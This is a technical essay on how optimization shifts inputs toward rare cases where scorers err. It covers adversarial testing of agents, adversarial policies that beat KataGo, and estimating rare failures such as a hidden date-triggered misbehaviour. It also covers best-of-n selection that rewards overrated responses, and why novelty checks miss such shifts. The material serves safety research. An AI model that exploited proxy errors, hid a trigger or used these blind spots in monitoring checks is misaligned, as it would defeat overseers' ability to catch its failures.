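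Importance weights, which set how much each training case counts, matter when a model must trade errors on some cases against errors on others, and a network that classifies every training case correctly no longer faces that trade-off. For linear classifiers on data that a straight boundary can separate, theorists had shown that long training leads to the boundary with the widest margin between the classes. That boundary depends on where the examples lie, not on their weights. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, later developed a mathematical account of the effect in deep networks.

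In Byrd and Lipton's experiments, penalizing large network parameters restored some of the effect of weighting examples, but dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, did not. Stopping training early also preserves the effect. When Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned BERT, a language model, the example weights lost their influence only after more than 100 passes through the training data, and developers typically use three or four. These findings fit those of Sagawa and colleagues, whose reweighted models did well with strong penalties or early stopping. The effect fades because the model fits the whole training set, so it may not fade in a model that never does.

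### What an ordinary test can detect

Like a training sample of the same size, a random test set of 1,000 cases has a 37% chance of containing no plans from A. It has only about a 33% chance of containing even one plan from A that the scorer gets wrong. Estimating the error rate on A to within 10 percentage points takes about 90 plans from A, and so about 90,000 random test cases.

Even a very large test can't show where the errors are if it reports only the average. A second scorer that errs on 0.14% of every kind of plan would have the same average error as the scorer in the running example. But if A grew to half of the plans, the second scorer would still err on 0.14%, while the first would err on 20%. Separate results for each group would reveal the difference, but only if the tester thought of the group and had enough examples of it. Sagawa and colleagues made the Waterbirds test set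 with as many waterbirds on land as on water, because otherwise the rare groups would have been too small to measure. They could do this because they created the images themselves.

### Searching the ordinary range for failures

A tester can use optimization to look for failures. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) tested simulated agents that drove a car or kept a humanoid body standing, where failure meant hitting a wall or falling over. An adversary program drew many starting conditions (track shapes or body poses) from the ordinary test distribution, and a second model estimated how likely the agent was to fail from each. The adversary then ran the agent from the condition with the highest estimate, and repeated the process until the agent failed.

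This is best-of-n sampling applied to situations. The table shows the median, over five agents, of the expected number of runs needed to find a failure.

| Task | Random testing | 100 candidates | 1,000 candidates | 10,000 candidates | 100,000 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 | 23 | 5 | 3 | – |
| Humanoid | 110,000 | – | 173 | 33 | 11 |

With 1,000 candidates, the driving agent went from crashing once in 1,000 runs to crashing once in five, although every track came from the ordinary range. The humanoid's failure rate rose about 640-fold with 1,000 candidates, not far below the 1,000-fold limit for best-of-n. With 100,000 candidates it rose about 10,000-fold, a tenth of the 100,000-fold limit. These ratios compare medians, so they are rough. The driving agents had trained on tracks with sharper turns than those in the test, so the ordinary test range differed from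 their training distribution.

The finished humanoid agents failed too rarely to supply training examples for the model that predicted failures, so Uesato and colleagues trained it on failures from earlier stages of each agent's training. This works only if the weaker versions fail in similar ways to the finished agent. Simply rerunning the starting conditions that had caused failures during training was much less effective. For the humanoid, it took a median of 10,000 runs to find a failure, and for one agent it found none.

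Random testing also gave little help in choosing between versions of an agent. The researchers compared 50 versions of the humanoid agent from different points in training, and 36 never failed under random testing. The version chosen using the adversary's predictions was more than three times as reliable as the one chosen by random testing. Reliability did not improve steadily during training, so the latest version wasn't necessarily the most reliable.

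The same predictions can help estimate how often an agent fails in ordinary use. They are used in importance sampling, which draws dangerous conditions more often and then corrects for this by dividing each result by how much more likely the sampling made those conditions than they are in ordinary use. This took 15,000 runs instead of 510,000 to estimate the humanoid's failure rate to within a factor of three with 95% confidence.

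### The attacks on KataGo

An opponent can steer a system towards situations where it performs badly. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained programs to beat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go. KataGo had learned by playing against itself. Each attacking program played against a fixed copy of KataGo and could query its network, but couldn't read or change its weights. In the games, it could only make ordinary moves.

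The most successful attack leads KataGo to build a large ring-shaped group of stones and then captures the group. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo used 4,096 search steps per move, a setting that Wang and colleagues estimate to be much stronger than the best human players. At ten million steps per move, which can take more than an hour on a home computer, the attack still won 72% of 50 games. KataGo typically predicted a win with over 99% confidence for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. Yet the attacking program lost to human amateurs. A Go expert on the research team learned the attack's strategy from game records and used it to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot.

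These results don't show whether ring-shaped groups had occurred in KataGo's training games before the attack. Legal moves can produce them, but two copies of a strong program playing each other may build them very rarely or never. Wang and colleagues point out that self-play tends to find and remove weaknesses that are easy to discover. The original attack may therefore be a frequency shift, or it may have reached positions that were effectively absent from the training data.

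From mid-December 2022, KataGo's training data more clearly included the attack, because its developers began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which the attack was already under way. That share is close to A's 0.1%. The original attack gradually stopped working and won none of 50 games against a May 2023 network using 32 search steps per move. But after further training, the attacking program won 47% of 400 games against the same network using 4,096 steps per move. It still captured ring-shaped groups, though in a slightly different way.

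*Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) describes later versions of the attack. One won 65% of games against KataGo's December 2023 network at 4,096 steps. In February 2024, the developer added positions from that attack to the training data. The researchers then trained another version, which used larger, oblong rings and won 56% of games against the May 2024 network at 65,536 steps.

KataGo kept losing in rare but familiar situations if the relevant feature is a ring-shaped group, but each new attack may have introduced something new if the ring's shape also matters. Either way, a small share of training examples defended KataGo against one fixed opponent but not against an opponent that kept optimizing. The later attacks required more computation for each percentage point of win rate, and Wang and colleagues consider it plausible that much more such training could make exploiting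 KataGo require an impractical amount of computation.

### Estimating probabilities too small to sample

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) studies how to estimate the probability that a model's output has some property, such as being a failure, over a given distribution of inputs, when that probability is too low to measure by random sampling. If the probability is far below 1 in n, then n random inputs will almost always produce no instance, so the count can't distinguish a probability of 10^-10 from one of 10^-20. The difference could matter a great deal under optimization, because picking the best of a million candidates could raise the first probability to as much as 1 in 10,000, but the second to at most 1 in 100 trillion.

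In *Low probability estimation*, a talk on work at the Alignment Research Center, Hilton (2025) says the main reason to study such small probabilities is that they can grow greatly when the distribution shifts. His example is a model that behaves normally until it infers that the year is 2032. Testers might struggle to write documents that convince the model it is 2032. They could instead define a distribution of documents with many details filled in at random, so that a few documents might be convincing, and estimate the probability of bad behaviour across the whole distribution. They would still have to choose a distribution that gives the trigger some probability.

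The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* proposes estimating the probability of rare failures from a network's internal structure, without finding any input that causes one. Suppose a catastrophe requires 20 internal features to be active at once, and each is active on 1% of inputs. If the features are independent, the probability of catastrophe is (1/100)^20, or 10^-40, but if they always occur together, it is 1%. One proposed method approximates the input distribution, for example as a bell curve in many dimensions, and calculates how each layer of the network changes it. The distribution at the last layer then gives an estimated probability of failure.

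Hilton and his colleagues tested several methods on small language models with one to four layers. In place of a catastrophe, they used a harmless event, in which the model ranked one particular token, such as "tree", as the most likely to come next. They used a billion samples to measure the true probabilities, which lay between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Each method could use about as much computation as 100,000 runs of the model.

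Bell curves described the extremes of the models' internal values poorly, so the best method based on internal structure instead split the final internal state from each run into two parts and combined every first part with every second part. This turned n runs into n² artificial states, on the assumption that the two parts vary independently. The method did better than random sampling but worse than importance sampling. The Alignment Research Center likewise reports that its methods had not surpassed importance sampling. For now, the argument for using internal structure depends on situations in which a search can't find the trigger at all, such as when the trigger is a condition built on a cryptographic function that is easy to compute but hard to reverse.

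*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) addresses the same problem for probabilities between 10^-5 and 10^-9. It introduces a scoring rule for comparing methods, since an underestimate can miss a real danger and an overestimate can waste effort on a false alarm. Its estimator breaks a rare event into a series of score levels and multiplies the probabilities of passing from each level to the next. If one input in ten passes each level, the probability of passing nine levels is one in a billion, but each step is common enough to measure by sampling.

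### Rare does not mean hard

Rarity alone doesn't cause errors. A program that has learned the rule for addition can add two numbers that never appeared together in its training data. If the scorer erred on 0.1% of the plans in A, as it does on other plans, its overall error rate would stay at 0.1% even if A's share rose to half.

A group's size is also a poor predictor of how badly a model will do on it. Under standard training, worst-group accuracy was lower on CelebA than on Waterbirds, although CelebA's smallest group had about 25 times as many training images. MultiNLI's smallest group was the rarest of the three, at 0.7% of the training data, but worst-group accuracy there was only 17 points below the average. The tasks differ in other ways, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of rarity, but it suggests that the strength of the shortcut matters too.

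Go has roughly 10^172 possible positions, so a position from the middle of a game has almost certainly never occurred before. KataGo still plays most such positions at a superhuman level, because what it has learned applies to them. The humanoid agents tested by Uesato and colleagues had probably never started from those exact poses before either, yet they fell about once in 110,000 runs. Rare situations become dangerous when they share a feature for which the learned rule is wrong, such as a ring-shaped group of stones.

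But an optimizer chooses among rare sets by score, not at random. Suppose there are 1,000 rare sets, and the scorer handles 999 as well as it handles ordinary plans but greatly overrates the plans in the last one. A developer who checked 20 sets at random would have a 98% chance of finding nothing wrong. An optimizer with enough candidates would choose plans from the overrated set.

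## How far the error rate can rise

The average error under the training distribution P, combined with a measure of how far optimization has shifted the frequencies of situations, sets an upper limit on the error rate after optimization. The average error alone doesn't determine that rate.

### Old error plus a covariance

Let err(x) be 1 if the scorer is wrong about situation x and 0 if it is right. The average of err under P is the old error rate, and its average under Q is the new one. As long as Q stays inside the support of P,

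new error = average under P of w(x) × err(x).

The average of a product equals the product of the two averages plus the covariance, which measures how strongly two quantities rise and fall together. The average of w under P is always 1, because adding up P(x) × Q(x)/P(x) over all situations simply adds up Q(x). Therefore

new error = old error + covariance under P of w and err.

The error rate rises only if the situations that become more common are, on balance, ones the scorer gets wrong more often than average. If the scorer does as well on a rare set as on everything else, the covariance is zero, and making that set more common leaves the error rate unchanged. If the optimizer favours situations that the scorer handles better than average, the covariance is negative and the error rate falls.

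### Best-of-1,000 in the running example

In the running example, best-of-1,000 raises the share of A from 0.1% to 63.2%. The scorer still errs on 40% of the plans in A and on 0.1% of the others, so the new error rate is

0.632 × 0.40 + 0.368 × 0.001 ≈ 0.253, or about 25%.

Of this, 25.2 percentage points come from the covariance and the other 0.14 from the old error rate. The new error rate is about 180 times the one the developer measured, although every kind of plan was already in the training data. A's share of the scorer's errors rises from about 29% in training to more than 99% among the winners of best-of-1,000.

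| Candidates | Share of A among winners | Error rate | Multiple of the old error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.14% | 1 |
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.50% | 3.6 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 3.9% | 28 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 25% | 181 |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 40% | 286 |

The error rate levels off at 40%, the scorer's assumed error rate on A.

### Three upper limits

A developer usually doesn't know where the errors are, so they can't calculate the covariance. But three bounds need only the old error rate and one number that describes the shift. To apply them to the example, we can use a density ratio of 632 for all of A and 0.37 for all other plans.

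The simplest bound uses the largest density ratio, w_max. No mistake can become more than w_max times as common, so

new error ≤ w_max × old error.

In the example this gives 632 × 0.14%, or 88%.

Another bound uses the coverage coefficient C, the average density ratio under Q. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of a product is at most the square root of the product of the average squares. The average of w² under P equals the average of w under Q, which is C. Squaring err changes nothing, because it is always 0 or 1. So

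new error ≤ √(C × old error).

Here C is 0.632 × 632 + 0.368 × 0.37, or about 400, and the bound is 75%. Applying the same inequality to the covariance gives a slightly sharper version:

new error ≤ old error + √((C − 1) × old error × (1 − old error)).

The sharper version also gives a limit of 75% in the example. It is more useful for small shifts, since it correctly gives 0.14% when there is no shift (C = 1), while the simpler version gives 3.7%. The new error rate could reach the sharper limit only if w and err were perfectly correlated. In the example their correlation is 0.34, so the error rate rises by about a third of the maximum possible increase.

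The last bound uses the KL divergence, the average of log w under Q. Suppose we sort all situations into just two groups, those the scorer gets right and those it gets wrong. Merging situations into groups can't increase the KL divergence. If e is the old error rate and q the new one, then

q × log(q/e) + (1 − q) × log((1 − q)/(1 − e)) ≤ KL divergence.

In the example, the KL divergence is 0.632 × log 632 + 0.368 × log 0.37, or about 3.7 nats. Solving for the largest possible q gives 66%. The bound q ≤ (KL divergence + log 2) / log(1/e) can be computed directly and is slightly weaker, at 67%.

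All three limits are far above the actual 25%, mainly because the average error doesn't show where the errors are. Suppose the scorer were wrong about every plan in A and about 0.04% of the rest. Its error rate in training would still be 0.14%, but after best-of-1,000 selection it would be 63%. A developer who knew only the average error and the exact density ratios couldn't rule this out, so no bound based on that information could be lower than 63%.

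The KL bound is the tightest of the three here, but only because the old error rate is fairly high. The next table keeps the same three measures of the shift and lowers the old error rate.

| Old error rate | Limit from largest ratio | Limit from C | Limit from KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14% | 88% | 75% | 66% |
| 0.01% | 6.3% | 20% | 48% |
| 0.0001% | 0.06% | 2.0% | 31% |

The limit from the largest ratio falls in proportion to the old error rate e, and the limit from C falls with the square root of e. The KL limit falls much more slowly, roughly as one over the logarithm of 1/e, so cutting the scorer's old error rate by a factor of 1,400 only about halves it. A KL divergence of 3.7 nats can move 31% of the probability onto a set that had one chance in a million, because KL divergence depends on the logarithm of the probability ratio, and the natural logarithm of 300,000 is less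 than 13. Reinforcement learning often penalizes KL divergence, but a divergence that looks moderate doesn't show that very rare failures have stayed rare.

### Why a finite ratio promises little

If Q stays inside the support of P, the density ratio is finite, but the error rate can rise to 100%. If Q contained only the scorer's mistakes, each in proportion to its old frequency, the density ratio for those mistakes would be 1/0.0014, or about 715. The largest-ratio bound is therefore useful only if the ratio is well below one over the old error rate. In the earlier example of an agent that makes 40 choices in a row, one state became about 1,470 times as frequent. With an old error rate of 0.14%, a ratio of that size puts the bound above 100%, so it doesn't limit the new error rate.

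A ratio with no upper limit can also be less harmful than it sounds. In the earlier bell-curve example, the mean of a measurement moved from 0 to 1 and the density ratio grew without limit, so the largest-ratio bound is useless. But C is only about 2.7 and the KL divergence is 0.5 nats. If the old error rate is 0.14%, the bound from C limits the new rate to 6.2%, and the KL bound limits it to 14%. In the worst case, where all the errors lie in the highest 0.14% of measurements, the shift raises the error rate to 2.3%. Very high ratios add little to the error rate here because Q rarely produces the measurements that have them.

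If the mean moved to 3 instead, the worst-case error rate would be about 50%. The support is the same in both cases, so a check based only on the support couldn't distinguish a shift that can raise the error rate to 2.3% from one that can raise it to 50%.

### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

Rare situations can become common through a system's own mistakes, as well as through an optimizer that selects for a high score. In imitation learning, a system learns to act by copying recorded decisions of an expert, such as a human driver. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) describes a car that learns when to brake. In the recordings, the driver's previous action almost always predicts the next one, so the system may learn to repeat its last action. If it then brakes by mistake, its next input shows that it just braked, and it keeps braking. A human driver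 rarely brakes for no reason, so a situation that was rare or absent in the recordings becomes common after one error.

The analysis uses four quantities besides the density ratio:

- T is the number of decisions in one run.
- ε is the learner's error rate, the share of decisions on which it disagrees with the expert, measured in situations that the expert encounters.
- The cost of each step lies between 0 and 1, and excess cost is the learner's expected total cost over a run minus the expert's.
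- u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards.

If the cost simply counts disagreements with the expert, u is 1, because an expert who takes over adds no further disagreements.

Spencer and colleagues distinguish three regimes, assuming unlimited training data to isolate how errors compound. In the "easy" regime, the learner's class of models includes the expert's rule. With enough data the error rate can go to zero, and a rate of exactly zero stays zero under any finite density ratio. They report that the benchmarks used in recent imitation-learning research were all in this regime, and that plain copying solved them as long as researchers didn't restrict the class of models. Good results on those benchmarks are therefore weak evidence of how well a method handles compounding errors.

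In the "Goldilocks" regime, the learner can't represent the expert's rule exactly, so some error remains. But the expert visits every state with at least some small probability, so the density ratio between the states the learner visits and those the expert visits has an upper limit, w_max. (The paper writes this limit as C, but it is the largest ratio, not the coverage coefficient.) For plain copying,

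excess cost ≤ min(T × w_max × u × ε, T² × ε).

The first expression is the largest-ratio bound again. The learner's error rate in the states it visits is at most w_max × ε, it makes T decisions, and each mistake adds at most u. The second expression allows for mistakes from which the learner never recovers. The chance that it has made a mistake by any given step is at most T × ε, and after a mistake each of the T steps may add as much as 1.

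Suppose a run has 100 decisions, ε is 0.1% and u is 1. If the learner kept to the expert's mix of states, it would average 0.1 mistakes per run. With a largest ratio of 10, the limit on the excess cost is 1. With a largest ratio of 1,000, the first expression gives 100, so the second applies and the limit is 10. A finite ratio therefore gives a tighter limit than the general one only if w_max × u is less than T.

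In the "hard" regime, the learner can't represent the expert's rule, and the density ratio is infinite because the expert never visits some of the states that the learner can reach. The recordings contain no examples of how to recover from those states, so in the worst case the excess cost grows with T² × ε, and doubling the length of a run can quadruple it. The only way to avoid this is to have the expert repeatedly provide the right action for states the learner reaches, which reduces the upper limit on the excess cost to u × T × ε.

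Spencer and colleagues speculate that the Goldilocks regime is common in practice. They also argue that failures like the braking car result from limited data or a limited model. Other researchers had blamed the learner's confusion about cause and effect, because it performed worse when given more information (its own past actions). But in the experiments at issue, the learner could observe all the relevant variables, so plain copying would have learned the right behaviour with unlimited data that covered every situation and a model able to express the expert's rule. The learner's errors concentrate where it relies on a feature that predicts the expert's actions well but changes in frequency once the learner is in control, so the covariance between w and err in the identity above is positive.

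### Best-of-n with an imperfect proxy

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) applies similar reasoning to best-of-n with language models, where a reward model supplies the proxy score. Each response also has a true quality between 0 and R, which the procedure can't observe. The proxy's inaccuracy, ε_RM², is the average squared difference between the proxy score and the true quality over responses from the base model. The result compares best-of-n with some better way of responding, called the comparator, and the regret is the comparator's average true quality minus that of best-of-n.

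Let C* be the coverage coefficient of the comparator relative to the base model. C* is large if the comparator mostly gives responses that the base model seldom produces. Provided that n is at least some constant times C* × log(R/ε_RM), the regret is at most a constant times

R × C* × log(R/ε_RM) / n + √(n × ε_RM²).

The first term shrinks as n grows, because a larger set of candidates is more likely to include a response as good as the comparator's. The second term grows, because stronger selection also picks out more of the proxy's errors. This second term comes from the same Cauchy–Schwarz step as the bound from C. Best-of-n makes no response more than n times as likely, so its own coverage coefficient is at most n, and the average gap between proxy score and true quality among the winners is at most √(n × ε_RM²).

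As a rough illustration, if R = 1, C* = 10 and ε_RM = 0.01, and we ignore the constants and logarithms, the sum is 0.45 with 25 candidates, 0.20 with 100 and 0.50 with 2,500. The guarantee is weaker with too few or too many candidates. The best number depends on C* and ε_RM, which a developer may not know, and Huang and colleagues point out that it can also differ from prompt to prompt.

An upper bound can be too pessimistic, so they also proved a lower bound. For each n above some constant, there is a problem on which the regret of best-of-n is at least about √(n × ε_RM²), up to logarithmic factors. Their simplest construction has an ordinary response, a good one, and a bad one, which is the only member of the rare set A. The base model produces the bad response with probability 1/(2n), and the proxy ranks it first. With n = 1,000, that probability is 0.05%. If the proxy overrates the bad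 response by a full point on a scale from 0 to 1, this adds only 0.0005 to the average squared error. But the bad response appears among 1,000 candidates about 39% of the time, and best-of-n selects it whenever it appears.

The construction uses a different problem for each n, so it doesn't show that the regret on any one task keeps growing with √n. On a fixed task, the loss stops growing once the bad response nearly always wins.

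Even with the best choice of n, best-of-n can do worse than the best possible method using the same proxy. If C* stays fixed and ε_RM falls by a factor of 1,000, the guarantee for tuned best-of-n improves by a factor of only about 100, again ignoring logarithms, while the guarantee for the best possible method improves by the full 1,000. Huang and colleagues show that a method that penalizes chi-squared divergence achieves the full improvement.

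### Accuracy that rises and then falls

The researchers tested the theory on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics word problems with known answers. With each base model, they generated about 20,000 responses to each of about 1,000 test problems. To simulate best-of-n, they drew 50 random subsets of n responses and used a reward model to choose one response from each. With the smallest reward model, OASST, accuracy first rose above that of a single response and then fell as n increased, while the chosen responses' proxy scores were high. By n = 8,192, all four base models in the table below were less accurate with OASST than when they answered each problem once.

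The table gives the change in GSM8K accuracy with best-of-8,192, as a percentage of the base model's accuracy. The standard errors are about 1 to 2 percentage points.

| Base model | OASST | Gemma-RM | Llama-RM | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | −5.6% | +4.1% | +12.1% | +13.1% |
| Phi-3-Small | −3.1% | +1.2% | +5.7% | +5.9% |
| Mistral-7B | −12.1% | +22.5% | +58.3% | +63.7% |
| Llama-3-3B | −4.4% | +11.5% | +27.4% | +30.5% |

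The size of the shift explains little of the gain or loss in accuracy. If no two responses tie on score, best-of-8,192 has a coverage coefficient of about 4,096 and a KL divergence of about 8.0 nats with any proxy. But it made Mistral-7B 12% less accurate with one reward model and 64% more accurate with another. The results differ because of the covariance, which reflects whether the responses that became more common were mostly wrong or mostly right.

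For one GSM8K problem, Huang and colleagues found that ArmoRM scored every wrong answer below the highest-scoring correct one, so with enough candidates the winner would always be correct. They acknowledge that their theory can be too pessimistic in such cases. The experiment also gives limited support to their claim that best-of-n is suboptimal. Their own method avoided most of the decline at large n, but many of its advantages at n = 8,192 were not statistically significant, and best-of-n sometimes did better. They suspect that this is because answers in these tests are either right or wrong. In that case, the average and largest density ratios are the same for a comparator that gives only correct answers, and their theory predicts that well-tuned best-of-n will be close to optimal.

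Other researchers have found the same pattern. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) cites work from 2023 in which performance commonly rose and then fell as n grew. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested models that turn images and instructions into robot actions. As the number of candidate actions grew, selection increasingly favoured those with scores that were too high.

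*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) gives a simple condition for the rise and fall. Suppose the proxy scores of correct and wrong answers each follow a bell curve. If correct answers score higher on average but wrong answers have more widely spread scores, selection helps at first because of the higher average. With enough candidates, the highest score usually belongs to a wrong answer. The best wrong score catches up with the best correct one at roughly

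n = exp(d² / (2s²)),

where d is the difference between the averages and s the difference between the standard deviations. If d is 1, this happens at about 7 candidates for s = 0.5, 260 for s = 0.3 and 270,000 for s = 0.2. Tests with a few hundred candidates would show steady improvement in the last case, although accuracy would eventually fall. The formula marks where the two best scores meet, which isn't exactly where accuracy peaks.

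Accuracy can end up below that of a random choice, as it did with OASST. *Whether or Where?* (2026) proves this for a proxy score that equals true quality plus bell-curve noise. If the noise is widest at one level of quality, the selected response's quality approaches that level as n grows. So if the proxy is least reliable on poor responses, perhaps because its training data contained few of them, selection produces poor responses as n grows without limit.

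### Is squared error the right measure?

Sriraman and Block (2026) argue in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* that the earlier analysis, which Block co-wrote, measured the proxy's error in the wrong way. Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores. Doubling every score changes the squared error but not the winner, so a proxy can rank responses perfectly and still have an enormous squared error. Conversely, if most responses are nearly equal in quality, tiny errors can put many pairs in the wrong order while the squared error stays close to zero. Developers also usually train reward models on comparisons between two responses, and often have no numerical measure of true quality.

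Sriraman and Block therefore use the pairwise error, ε_pw. This is the probability that the proxy and the true quality disagree about which of two random responses from the base model is better, with a tie on only one side counting as half a disagreement. They measure success by the win rate, the probability that the chosen response is truly better than a random response from the base model, with ties again counting as half. The regret is now the comparator's win rate minus that of best-of-n, and it is at most a constant times

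n × ε_pw × log(1/ε_pw) + (the comparator's excess).

The excess is the part of the comparator's probability above M times the base model's, where M = n/log(1/ε_pw). It shrinks as n grows, because best-of-n can then reproduce larger density ratios.

Sriraman and Block prove that for any method that selects from sampled responses, some problem causes the same regret, up to a logarithmic factor. So with the right n, best-of-n is essentially optimal for win rate. They attribute the earlier result about its weakness to that paper's assumptions, not to a fundamental limitation of best-of-n. The two results are compatible because they measure both the proxy's error and success differently. When every answer is simply right or wrong, as in GSM8K, win rate and average quality are equivalent up to a constant factor.

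Choosing too large an n is still dangerous under the new measure. The first term now grows in proportion to n instead of √n, because it comes from the largest-ratio bound, under which best-of-n makes a disagreement at most n times as likely. If the proxy misorders 1% of pairs, this term reaches 100% at 100 candidates even without the logarithm. The single bad response from the earlier construction is also still a problem. If it is truly the worst response but the proxy ranks it first, the proxy misorders only about 0.1% of pairs because of it, yet best-of-1,000 chooses it 39% of the time.

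*Privacy Without Regret* (2026) warns that a high win rate can coexist with a large loss of true quality, but it counts wins by the proxy's scores. By that count, best-of-n beats a fresh response with probability n/(n + 1), or 99.9% for n = 1,000, however inaccurate the proxy is. Sriraman and Block count wins by true quality, so the warning doesn't apply directly to their result.

They do prove a related limitation, which is that a small pairwise error doesn't guarantee a small loss in average quality. A win rate measures how often a response is worse, but not how much worse. If a system gives a slightly better answer 99% of the time and a disastrous one 1% of the time, its win rate is about 99%. The win rate may be an acceptable summary for a chat assistant whose worst answers are dull, but it would be a poor one for the tax plans in the running example if a few of the overrated plans could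 bankrupt the people who followed them.

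## Why novelty checks stay silent

A developer could try to catch errors like these with a novelty check, which examines inputs one at a time and flags any that seem unlike the training data. A support-based check is a strict version that flags only inputs it classifies as outside the training support. In the running example, the developer would run the check on each winning plan before trusting the scorer's rating.

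### A two-line proof

Let F be the set of inputs that a check flags. Suppose the check never fires on the training distribution P, so P(F) = 0, and suppose Q stays inside the support of P.

1. Probabilities can't be negative, so if those in F add up to zero, every situation in F has zero probability under P.
2. Q gives no probability to situations that have none under P, so Q(F) = 0 and the check never fires under Q.

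The argument doesn't depend on the density ratio, so it holds whether Q makes A twice as common or 632 times as common. Best-of-1,000 raises the scorer's error rate from 0.14% to 25%, yet even a perfect support-based check flags nothing.

However, a finite sample can't show that a check never fires under P. If a check flags none of 10,000 fresh cases from the training distribution, it could still flag up to 0.03% of such cases, at the 95% confidence level. If all of those cases were in A, best-of-1,000 would raise the flag rate to about 19%. A check that flagged nothing in testing could therefore still be useful, but only if it flags cases that the optimizer selects for.

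### A budget for false alarms

Most checks give each input a novelty score, and the developer chooses a threshold that flags a small fraction α of training inputs. The flag rate under Q can then be anywhere from zero, if Q gives the flagged inputs no probability, to α × w_max, capped at 100%. This upper limit is the largest-ratio bound applied to flags instead of errors. With α = 1% and a largest ratio of 632, α × w_max exceeds 100%, so the flag rate could be anything from 0% to 100%.

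To see what determines the actual rate, we can split the whole support into 1,000 rare sets, including A, each with a probability of 0.1%. Because the sets are equally probable, the check's flag rates on them must average 1%. If it flags more than 1% of one set, it must flag less than 1% of others. For the table, we assume that best-of-1,000 favours one set, as it favoured A, and leaves the other plans in their old proportions.

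| Share of a set that the check flags | Largest possible number of such sets | Flag rate if best-of-1,000 favours one of them |
|---|---|---|
| None | 990 | 0.37% |
| 1% | 1,000 | 1.0% |
| 10% | 100 | 6.7% |
| 50% | 20 | 32% |
| 100% | 10 | 64% |

A check that can flag 1% of the training data can flag at most 10 of the 1,000 sets completely. If it does, it misses the other 990. When the optimizer favours one of those 990, the check flags 0.37% of the winning plans, compared with 1% of the training data.

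If an optimizer favoured a set at random, there would be a 99% chance that this check never flags it. The developer could improve the odds by having the check cover sets where the scorer is likely to err, but would then need to know about the scorer's errors as well as the training data. Removing flagged plans before selection doesn't fully solve the problem. If the scorer overrates 11 of the sets and the check covers 10 of them, an optimizer with enough candidates will choose plans from the eleventh.

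Flagging all of A would use only a tenth of the budget, but plans can be unusual in many other ways. Suppose there are 1,000 independent features, each present in one plan in a thousand. A check that flagged every plan with at least one of these features would flag 63% of the training data. To stay within the 1% budget, it could cover only 10 of them.

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) prove a more general limit in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*. If a check scores one input at a time and different inputs can share a score, there are shifted distributions under which it does no better than random guessing. This is true even if P is known exactly. In their example, the score is the input's probability under P. If 1,000 plans are equally probable and an optimizer moves all their probability onto one of them, that plan becomes 1,000 times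 as common, but the distribution of scores stays the same.

### What an ideal check would need to know

Zhang and colleagues also prove that when the supports of P and Q overlap, no check can separate the two without error. In the running example, the best possible check for recognizing winners of best-of-1,000 flags every plan in A, which would catch 63% of the winners and flag only 0.1% of training plans. The other 37% of the winners are ordinary plans, and no check could tell from any one of them that an optimizer chose it. Missing these does little harm, because the scorer rarely errs on ordinary plans.

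This ideal check flags the inputs with the highest density ratios. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no other check catches more inputs from Q at the same false alarm rate. But calculating the density ratio requires both P and Q, and a novelty check uses only P.

For the same reason, a more accurate model of the training data can make a worse check. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the training data follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the new data follow the same curve shifted to a mean of 2. A check based on the true training density rates −3 and 3 as equally suspicious, although −3 is much rarer than 3 in the new data. A check based on a wrong model, with its mean far to the left, rates higher values as more suspicious and does better.

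The usual measure of a novelty check is its AUROC, the probability that a random new input gets a higher novelty score than a random training input. A perfect check has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. In this example, the accurate model gets about 0.86 and the wrong one approaches 0.92. The wrong model does better only because its error happens to match the direction of the shift. If the new data moved to −2 instead, the wrong model would do far worse than chance.

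### Boundaries around the training data

Novelty checks compute different things, so they can give different results for a set that is rare but present in the training data. Suppose again that 10 of the 10,000 plans in the training sample are in A.

A one-class support vector machine draws a boundary around most of the training data and flags whatever falls outside. The developer limits the share of training cases the boundary may leave out. With a limit of 1%, it could leave out up to 100 plans, including all 10 from A, or it could enclose those 10 in a small separate region. A flexible boundary is more likely to enclose them this way than a smooth one. If the plans in A lie among ordinary plans in the features the check uses, almost any boundary will enclose them.

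A related method, Deep SVDD, trains a neural network to map the training data close to a single point and uses the distance from that point as the novelty score. The training minimizes the average distance, so 10 plans have little influence on the training. A may therefore end up far from the point, but it may also end up close if the network's output doesn't depend on what makes those plans unusual.

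### Density and typicality

Many other methods look for inputs in regions of low density. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Outlier Detection Methods* (Diers and Pigorsch, 2022) describes several, including some that estimate the density directly. These methods flag an input if its estimated density is below a threshold.

A rare set can have a high density if its members are very similar. Suppose one number describes each plan. Ordinary plans follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, while plans in the rare set A make up 0.1% of the data and have values around 6. If A's values also have a standard deviation of 1, A's density is at most about a thousandth of the ordinary peak, and a check that flags the 1% of plans with the lowest density catches nearly all of A. If A's values have a standard deviation of 0.001, its peak is as high as the ordinary one, and the same check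 flags only about 1% of A. An exploit that always takes nearly the same form could likewise have a density too high for the check to flag.

Density also depends on the choice of units. Describing plans by the logarithm of their cost instead of the cost itself changes which plans have low density, although no plan has become rarer. Li and colleagues point out that a ratio of two densities doesn't have this problem.

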